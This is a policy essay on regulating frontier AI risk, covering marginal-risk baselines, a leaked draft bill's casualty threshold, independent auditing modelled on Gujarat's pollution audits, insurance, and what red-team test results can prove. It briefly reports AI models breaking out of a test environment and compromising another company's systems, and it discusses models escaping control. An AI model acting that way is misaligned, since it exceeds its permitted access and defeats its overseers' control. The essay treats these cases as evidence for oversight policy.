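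Developers know even less about one another's safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection, and it would have had less evidence about a competitor's model. An outsider also can't see every filter or monitoring system, so a company may underestimate a rival's protections and weaken its own for no reason.

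The argument also fails if the careful company makes everyone go faster. Each firm can say its rivals force it to continue, although its own releases also put pressure on them. GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without copying its new reporting. In November 2026, Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to the Financial Times as relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), and the Future of Life Institute accused the company of racing towards AI that can improve itself. The institute is a campaigning group, but a company near the front of AI development has a harder time showing that others would have reached the same capabilities just as soon without it.

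Some evidence suggests that a leading developer can slow down alone, at least briefly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It acted without waiting for rivals to do the same, after its models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early signs that Astra might be "Critical". OpenAI reported great cost and delay, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A two-week pause is little evidence of whether a company could sustain a year-long one, but it weakens the claim that any unilateral delay is impractical.

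The judgment about rivals should also not rest with the company that gains from it. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had kept the promise to pause in its old policy and then relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to call its added risk small "even when it wasn't". GovAI initially reacted negatively to the new policy but came to prefer it because Anthropic openly admits the constraint there. That reasoning is fair, but Anthropic still has the same incentive whenever it uses marginal risk to justify a release under the new policy.

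### Keeping count of the total

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The first recommendation would take almost no effort. A developer could report two risk figures for each model, one measured against a fixed date such as 2023 and one against the models now on sale. The difference between them would show how far the baseline had moved.

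Williams and colleagues leave remedies to later work and ask that nobody treat comparison with competitors as best practice until there has been much more analysis and public debate. They note that even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that such comparisons could lead to "risk creep".

A government could go further and limit the total risk. Suppose it allowed at most 150 expected deaths a year in the example with 5% steps. Eight releases would bring the total to 148, and the ninth would exceed the limit. But the ninth model would be no worse than the first, and developers would have a reason to rush their releases to avoid being ninth. The government would have to make every developer, including those with models already on sale, strengthen its safeguards as the total approached the limit.

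No single company can do that, which is why GovAI argues that Anthropic's logic commits it to pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was not clearly better than having none, given how many state laws it would have overridden. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act together, alongside government measures, to keep safety in step with capabilities, and promises specific proposals on pacing soon.

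## Whether a numerical harm threshold should limit the power to stop a model

Anthropic's draft bill would let the federal government stop a dangerous AI model, but only to prevent a harm above a stated size. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. The draft takes its thresholds, 50 casualties and $1 billion, from California's SB 53, which uses them to define developers' duties rather than to limit the government's power.

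### What officials would have to prove

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, relays the bill's main terms from Politico. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

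Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would examine the company and its models. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the 72 hours would run from the end of the assessment. An evaluator who noticed the danger on the first day of a four-week assessment might not have to report it until day 31.

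The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge at the federal district court in Washington. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Judges usually give an agency more leeway when it defends an ordinary regulation. Under the draft, the developer could reopen every assumption in the government's estimate, and the judge would also have to consider how much an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public.

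The draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, though it would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could lower the threshold if it turned out to be too high.

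### The same figures in California's law

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must assess and report such risks even if nobody has proved in court that a harm would exceed 50 casualties.

Suppose experts think that an attack using a certain model would kill between 30 and 3,000 people. A developer in California has good reason to include the attack in its risk assessment, since being too cautious would at worst create some unnecessary work. To get a federal order under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge that the attack would kill more than 50 people, and the developer could argue for the low end of the range. The same uncertainty that gave the developer reason to assess the risk could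 therefore prevent the government from getting the order.

If California set its threshold too high, developers would leave some serious harms out of their assessments, but the state would keep whatever powers it already had to act against those harms. Under the draft, the power to stop a model would not cover harms below the threshold, and no other federal agency could act against them either.

California's law also includes the word "imminent", but uses it to require a faster warning. If a developer discovers that a safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours, even if only one person is in danger.

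Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the threshold by pointing out that it came from California law (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He explained where the figures came from, but not why a figure that legislators chose for paperwork duties would suit an emergency power.

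### Protection from political bans

Anthropic had reasons to want a clear limit. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 framework behind the draft, supports a government power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed" powers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company was then in court against the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk.

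The government was also already controlling releases without a public rule. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a Trump administration framework that was in effect a licensing system for AI models. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A developer can't plan around a rule it hasn't seen, and it can't easily show that officials have applied the rule unfairly.

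Some of the draft's critics share this worry. Mowshowitz complains that when officials first used their power to take down a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, they did it in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, cited the same incident as proof that the country needs a transparent and lawful procedure. It praised an earlier version of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, as the best attempt so far to design one.

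Most of the protection from a political ban would come from the court, though, rather than the threshold. An official who wanted to punish a company for its politics would have to show a judge evidence of a specific danger. Without it, the attempt should fail whether the threshold is 50 deaths or five. The threshold mainly protects a developer from an order that is well supported by evidence but concerns a smaller harm, such as a cyberattack that would kill 20 people. A company could reasonably argue that such a harm calls for a repair or a fine, and that shutting down a model that millions of people use goes too far. But a judge doesn't need a fixed minimum to weigh whether a shutdown is proportionate.

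It is also unclear how much the draft would protect companies from the rest of the government. TechSpot reports that under it, no other department, agency or office could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Cimino said the new power would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. Both statements can be true only if those other powers don't allow the government to suspend a model, and a company and the Pentagon would probably disagree about what counts as suspending one.

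### Three cases that all exceed 50 deaths

A threshold of 50 deaths specifies how large a harm must be, but a court also has to know how likely it must be. Each of the three invented cases below involves one of the draft's listed causes and a harm that would kill more than 50 people.

| Invented case | Chance | When | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals are using the model to attack hospital computers | 60% | Within a week | 60 | 36 |
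| The model could help someone release a pathogen | 2% a year | At any time | 100,000 | 2,000 a year |
| The model may escape control once companies rely on it more | 5% | In about three years | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

A judge would probably stop the model in the hospital case because the attack is clearly imminent, even though that attack has by far the lowest expected death toll. The escape has the highest, but a judge would almost certainly call it too distant.

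Whether a judge would grant the order in the pathogen case depends on what the judge takes "risk" to mean. A 2% chance of an attack in a year is about a one in 600 chance in a month. A judge who required an attack to be more likely than not in the coming month would refuse the order, as would one who required a chance of at least one in 100. A judge who thought one in 1,000 was enough would grant it.

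A judge might instead ask whether the model would cause more than 50 expected deaths in the next month. The pathogen would then meet the threshold, with about 167 expected deaths, and the hospital attack would not, with 36. So two reasonable readings of the same threshold would lead to opposite decisions in both cases. The "significant risk" test from the benzene case left similar room for different readings.

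Britain's nuclear regulator avoids the problem by specifying both the likelihood and the size of the harm. Its looser target for an accident that kills 100 or more people is one in 100,000 a year, and the risk in the pathogen case is 2,000 times higher. Copying the target into an AI law would not be enough, since nobody can measure the chance of a biological attack that precisely. But a judge would at least know that Congress did not expect proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not.

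### Harms that are slow or small

Cimino compared the proposed power with the way courts handle urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz objects that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He adds that officials in a workplace emergency can get a temporary order without warning the employer first, and argue the case afterwards.

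Another reason the comparison helps Anthropic less than Cimino suggests is that Anthropic's draft sets a high minimum for harm and requires the judge to consider what an order would cost. The workplace law has no minimum number of victims, and it treats a danger as imminent if it could kill or seriously hurt someone before the usual enforcement procedures would remove it. Since 2016, the emergency provision in the federal chemicals law has required officials to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical is an imminent hazard.

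The workplace meaning of "imminent" would suit AI better than the everyday one. Suppose a developer plans to let anyone download the pathogen model tomorrow, and an attack is unlikely for at least two years. The attack is not imminent in the everyday sense, but nobody can recall the model once it is released, so an order issued when an attacker is ready would be useless. A court that asked how long the government could safely wait would therefore act before the release.

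The threshold could also prevent the power from being used when a model causes many smaller harms. If criminals used a model for 1,000 cyberattacks that each did $10 million in damage, the total would be $10 billion, but each attack would reach only 1% of the threshold. Most of the losses in Anterola and colleagues' estimate of AI's effect on cybercrime were of this kind. California's definition requires the damage to come from a single incident, and a judge who read the federal threshold the same way could not add the attacks together.

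A minor incident may also be a warning of a major one. Mowshowitz agrees with critics that the thresholds are too high, and cites the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. To act on such a warning under the draft, the government would have to prove that the next escape would happen soon and be far more destructive.

### What a judge would weigh

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. If the model in the pathogen case also saved 1,000 lives a year by helping doctors with diagnoses, a three-month block would cause 250 deaths and prevent 500 expected deaths. A judge who followed the instruction literally would count only the 250 deaths caused by the block.

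The omission might matter less in practice than Calvin fears, because the judge would already have heard the government's evidence about the attack. It would still give the developer's lawyers a useful argument, which Congress could remove by telling the judge to weigh both harms.

Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to take a model down first and quickly defend the decision in court afterwards. He sees a serious potential for abuse, especially if officials merely threaten to use the power. A time limit would reduce that danger. For example, the law might let the government halt a model for two weeks on modest evidence but require much stronger evidence to extend the halt. If a model brings its users $10 billion of benefits a year, a two-week halt would cost them about $380 million. That is a large loss if the alarm is false, but small compared with the losses from a pandemic. Officials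 could still hurt a company badly by halting its model during an important launch, so the law would also need to limit repeat orders.

Reversing the burden of proof would be the biggest change. In another essay from June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI models with aircraft and wrote that government should block or reverse their release if they "do not meet high standards of safety". An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe before selling it, and the regulator does not have to prove that a crash is imminent. Under the draft, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous, with less information than the developer has. Mowshowitz points out that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be the evaluator, whom the developer would choose.

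### The response, up to December 2026

Safety advocates, who usually count Anthropic as an ally, attacked the draft within days. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. But he thought the draft was better on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research.

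Cimino replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He was less definite about the power to block. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" and that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold, but he offered no new wording or figure.

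Anthropic had been cautious about this power before. In July, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, three senators had nearly agreed on an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek court orders, while pushing for developers to disclose their risks publicly. The account relies on unnamed sources and leaves out how broad the power would have been, so Anthropic may have had good reasons to object. Still, the earlier objection makes the high bar in the October draft seem less likely to be a mistake.

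On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit both how fast AI can improve itself and the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei added that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a law would reverse much of the draft's effect on the states. A limit on pace would also apply before anyone could identify an imminent catastrophe, so it could address dangers that develop slowly and that the October test would miss.

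A week later, Amodei said that he had not read the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he explained that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that his staff went further than intended and wrote the part on state laws too broadly. He said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and he would lobby in person for AI rules in the coming months.

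The president could also veto any bill that creates a new federal power to stop a model. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want strict AI rules and the administration to prefer lighter ones. He sees the threat of a veto as a chance for compromise. A narrow power with a high harm threshold is an obvious compromise, but once it became law, supporters of a stronger power would need another act of Congress.

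## Who should calculate the risk, and who should pay

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a developer would probably choose, and could also pay, the evaluator whose warning could lead the government to stop its model. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had a similar arrangement with their pollution auditors. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limits when someone other than the factory chose, paid and checked them.

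### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to send the state pollution board a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. According to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, the plant could fire the auditor at the end of the year.

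*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that the auditors faced strict rules on paper. They needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

These rules didn't produce honest reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical plant cost around 40,000, so auditors presumably skipped some. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but when independent teams measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

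In 2009, Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board to change the arrangement for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other 240 carried on as before. Each of the 233 had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

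| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the new incentives rather than from a better set of auditors.

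The repeat checks also proved the misreporting. A cluster of results just under a limit might only mean that plants clean up just enough to comply, but the colleges' readings showed no such cluster, which ruled this out. A regulator who sees several AI test results just below a threshold can't tell from those results alone whether they were misreported, and would need someone else to repeat the tests.

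Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new arrangement. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, puts the drop at 28%. This result is less solid than the one on honesty. It came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, the share of readings within the limits barely changed, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves the effect.

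The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the board often threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold or to cut off their electricity. It rarely threatened plants that were slightly over. Accurate audits reduced pollution only where the board was likely to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new arrangement contributed, because they had too few plants to test the parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but this evidence is not experimental. They doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, since an unchecked auditor can just keep the extra money. A government that copied only one part, such as the central pool, could not count on the 80% improvement.

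### What the same arrangement would look like for AI

A regulator could assign assessors to AI developers. Assigning them at random would be less useful than it was in Gujarat, where about 40 firms audited hundreds of plants, because there are only a few qualified AI assessors and perhaps ten frontier developers. Assessors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when getting to know a client is expensive. A three-year assignment would work if the developer could not refuse the assessor or end the contract early.

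The developer can still bear the cost. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, and J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed price for an auditor assigned by software. Banning payments that depend on the result is not enough, because an assessor on a flat fee still has a reason to please the developer if the developer awards next year's contract. The fee also has to cover the work, or assessors will skip the expensive parts, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did.

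Access is harder to arrange for AI than for pollution. An inspector can take a sample from a chimney or a drain, but an AI assessor needs the developer's help to examine unreleased models and internal logs and to talk to the staff who wrote the risk estimate. Gujarat's auditors had to send their reports to the pollution board as well as the plant. AI assessors should likewise have to send theirs to the regulator, so that a developer with a veto over publication, like the one Anthropic held over METR's early reviews, could not keep the findings from the regulator.

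Repeat checks would need some adjustment for AI assessments. If the colleges repeated one reading in five at random, they had an 89% chance of repeating at least one of an auditor's ten falsified readings (1 − 0.8^10). An AI assessor may write only one or two reports a year, so a regulator that rechecked one report in five would miss most of the bad ones. It would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every report.

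A second AI assessor can rerun a test, recalculate a total or check whether the safety filters are switched on, but can't measure the true chance of a catastrophe the way the colleges could measure the pollution. A bonus for accuracy would therefore make sense for test results, but for probabilities it would reward assessors for predicting the second assessor's estimate.

Finally, somebody must be able to remove bad assessors, but that power is of little use if the regulator never checks their work. Gujarat could remove auditors long before the experiment, but officials gave the audits only a cursory look because they assumed the reports were unreliable.

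### What lawmakers have chosen so far

California's governor signed two laws on AI assessors on 9 September 2026. Under the first, the state will designate private "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, but those that do may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Each organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings on any particular developer.

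The second law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, and they must describe any important gaps in their access. They give their report to the developer, and the law does not require them to send the state a copy.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from discussing a job with the developer during the audit. People can therefore still audit a developer they hope to join a month later, which is a serious weakness in a field where developers are the obvious next employer.

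California does not yet require frontier developers to have their risk estimates audited. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects such requirements to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the part of its law on safety frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The law also has rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report (Davis Wright Tremaine). The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at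 most 0.2% of that revenue, which is a much weaker threat than losing electricity.

A compliance audit also differs from a second opinion on the risk. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as safe if it scores below 50% on some test, and the model scores 45%. An auditor who thinks the limit should have been 20% can still confirm that the developer followed its framework. The auditor's report must include recommendations, so the auditor could suggest a lower limit there, but the developer would still be in compliance.

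| Arrangement | Does the developer need an assessor? | Who chooses | Who pays | Who must receive the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat experiment | Yes | Random draw | Central pool | The plant and the regulator |
| California, SB 813 | No | Developer | Developer, at market rates | Not specified |
| California, AB 1405 | Only if another law requires an audit | Developer | Developer, reasonable fee | The developer |
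| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, every year | Developer | Developer | The public, under the law's publication rules |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Probably the developer | Developer may pay | The Commerce Department, if the evaluator finds a serious danger |

All four AI arrangements appear to let the developer choose the assessor. The state laws rely on qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of penalties or removal to keep assessors honest. Gujarat had much the same safeguards before the experiment, and nearly three in ten readings were false.

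The comparison may be too pessimistic, because only a few organisations assess frontier models and they would lose a great deal if the public stopped trusting them. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence even though it depends on the company for access. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator watching. They cite evidence of biased ratings from credit rating agencies, whose market is very concentrated.

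### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for AI auditing. It proposes four levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues want it to be the minimum for all frontier developers.

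They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level.

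This means a dishonest developer could still mislead a competent auditor today. The labels are useful because a regulator who reads "AAL-1" would know that the auditor relied mostly on the developer's own information, whereas "independently audited" could mean almost anything.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures of risk instead of only checking the company's. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held. For example, a finding that depends on working safety filters would lapse if the developer switched them off.

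The executive summary's only recommendation on payment is to urgently explore alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. This is cautious, given how central payment was in Gujarat. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they know this market unusually well and have an interest in how it develops.

### Protection from lawsuits

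Developers have little reason to volunteer for a strict audit unless they get something in return. Under one proposal, the state would license private assessors and protect a developer from some lawsuits if a licensed assessor approved its model. An early version of SB 813 took this approach. Under the version that became law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system.

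The change was probably wise, because legal protection makes approval far more valuable and gives a developer more to gain from finding the most lenient assessor. Assessors who compete for customers would then have a reason to be lenient. The proposal would be safer if the state assigned the assessors, repeated some of their tests, and withdrew the protection when a developer had concealed evidence. Without those conditions, injured people could lose their right to compensation because the developer had chosen a lenient assessor.

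Protection from lawsuits would also weaken another possible check, which is insurance.

### When an insurer's estimate would help

An insurer that understates a risk charges too little and loses money when the harm occurs. Unlike an auditor on a flat fee, it therefore has a financial reason to question a developer's low estimate.

Suppose an insurance policy pays up to $1 billion if a model causes a $100 billion catastrophe (these numbers are invented). The developer puts the chance at 0.1% a year, which implies an average payout of $1 million a year. If every insurer wants at least $10 million a year for the policy, they may think the chance is closer to 1%. A regulator could then ask both sides to explain the difference. The price would not reflect the other $99 billion of damage, because the insurer would not cover it.

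The premium may also be high for reasons other than the size of the risk. Insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand and for the capital they must hold in case of a large claim. So a regulator should ask to see the insurer's calculation as well as the premium.

A low price can be just as misleading. If five insurers put the chance at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 3%, the developer will probably buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate, much as German firms may have borrowed from whichever bank had the most optimistic model. The regulator would learn more from all five quotes than from the policy the developer bought.

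Insurance can supply a second estimate of the risk only if the policy covers the harm, because an insurer that excludes the harm has no reason to work out how likely it is. Insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and, when buying AI services, to require frontier developers to have explicit cover.

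The price of liability insurance also depends on whether victims could win compensation. If a law protects an approved developer from lawsuits, the developer's insurer would pay out less and can charge less, even though the model is just as dangerous. The same applies if nobody could prove which model helped an attacker.

Insurers are likely to be most useful for cyberattacks, because they pay claims every year and can correct their prices. They would be least useful for a pandemic or an escaped model. No insurer has a record of such events to learn from, and an insurer would have little reason to worry about losses beyond those that would bankrupt it. An insurer's willingness to cover a developer should not count as evidence that these risks are low.

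### The practical objections

Assessors are in short supply. Illinois's start date gave the field about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors' competence. It warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits, Citizen Portal reports.

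The Chamber has a point, since a place on a register can make a bad auditor look respectable. But there are also few frontier developers, so ten teams could audit ten companies every year. When no single organisation has all the skills, a regulator could form a team from several, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. University researchers or government scientists could do the repeat checks. Gujarat used engineering colleges, which had no prospect of being hired by the plants.

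Developers also worry that audits will expose their secrets, and some of the information would help attackers or rivals. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases the regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter one. Under SB 813, an assessor that removes something from its annual report to the state must describe the kind of information and why it was sensitive, and keep the original for five years. Legislators could apply the same rule to the audits themselves, so that officials could later check whether a developer had used secrecy to hide an embarrassing result.

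The cost to small firms depends on how the law divides it. Illinois exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which spares small firms the cost but would also exempt one with a dangerous model. A central pool could solve this by paying for audits. A levy of 0.5% of revenue on ten developers that each earned $500 million would raise $25 million a year. If an audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), the pool could pay for all ten developers' audits and have $5 million left to audit small companies whose models worried the regulator.

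The most serious objection is that the arrangement relies on a competent and honest regulator. The blogger gulzar05 (2017), in *The plumbing of third party audits*, argues that the Gujarat experiment proved the value of a system that weak governments can't run. Enthusiastic researchers supervised the repeat checks, and an ordinary pollution board would struggle to manage even one round of audits. Gulzar05 would have preferred evidence on whether one round works without the repeat checks.

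The post also suggests why the board tolerated bad audits for years. The court that ordered them seemed satisfied, officials did not want the extra work, polluters preferred things as they were, and the state government cared more about growth. An AI regulator could face similar pressures, and the companies it regulates would be far richer. It will also need money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. That bill only covered enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them.

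Gujarat did later manage to introduce random assignment statewide, which partly answers gulzar05's objection. But J-PAL's account of the statewide system does not mention repeat checks, which gulzar05 thought too demanding, so the state may have dropped them. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their experiment lasted only two years and that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

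Some protections don't depend on the regulator's good intentions. In Gujarat, software assigns auditors to plants, so officials can't favour or punish a plant by choosing its auditor. That should appeal to AI developers who fear political interference, because a hostile government could otherwise send a hostile assessor. Funding audits through a levy fixed in law would make it harder for politicians to stop them by cutting a budget. And if assessors could publish their conclusions without the developer's or the regulator's permission, a captured agency would find it harder to suppress an unfavourable report.

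## How much weight a developer's estimate should carry

A better assessor would not remove every weakness in a risk estimate. The US National Research Council studied how agencies assess cancer risks in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). In a letter introducing the report, the council's chairman wrote that the basic problem was incomplete data, and that reorganising who does the assessments would not fix it. Incomplete data is also the basic problem in estimating the risk of AI catastrophes. An honest assessor can report what the tests found, but the tests may support only a weak claim.

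### What a clean record can show

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a formula, the rule of three, for complications they had not yet seen. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The chance that an event with probability p does not happen in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A surgeon who has not cut a bile duct in 300 operations can therefore say only that the rate is probably below one in 100.

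A regulator would need about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that a type of AI model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing one in a year. A model-year is one model in use for one year, so with 50 such models in use at a time, this would take 600 years.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

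AI developers are in a worse position because they often replace their models. Adding last year's model-years to this year's assumes that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, and the regulator wants to know whether that is true. Model-years also aren't independent of one another. If no capable terrorist tried to use AI in a given year, all 50 models would have a clean record for the same reason, and the regulator would have learned little about any of them.

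Developers can run thousands of tests much faster than they can collect model-years. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what testers can conclude when a model refuses every harmful request they send. The last column uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 such requests.

| True rate of harmful answers | Clean trials needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that 520 trials find nothing |
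| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. The figures also assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request. Kaur estimates that with groups of 25 similar requests and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of requests. If an expert makes 100 attempts and adjusts each one based on the last, they count as a single trial.

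Better testers can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a team would break through the safeguards of 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, and three independent failures reduce them by a factor of 729. But someone has to measure the 90% rate on a model already known to be dangerous, and Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports such a figure.

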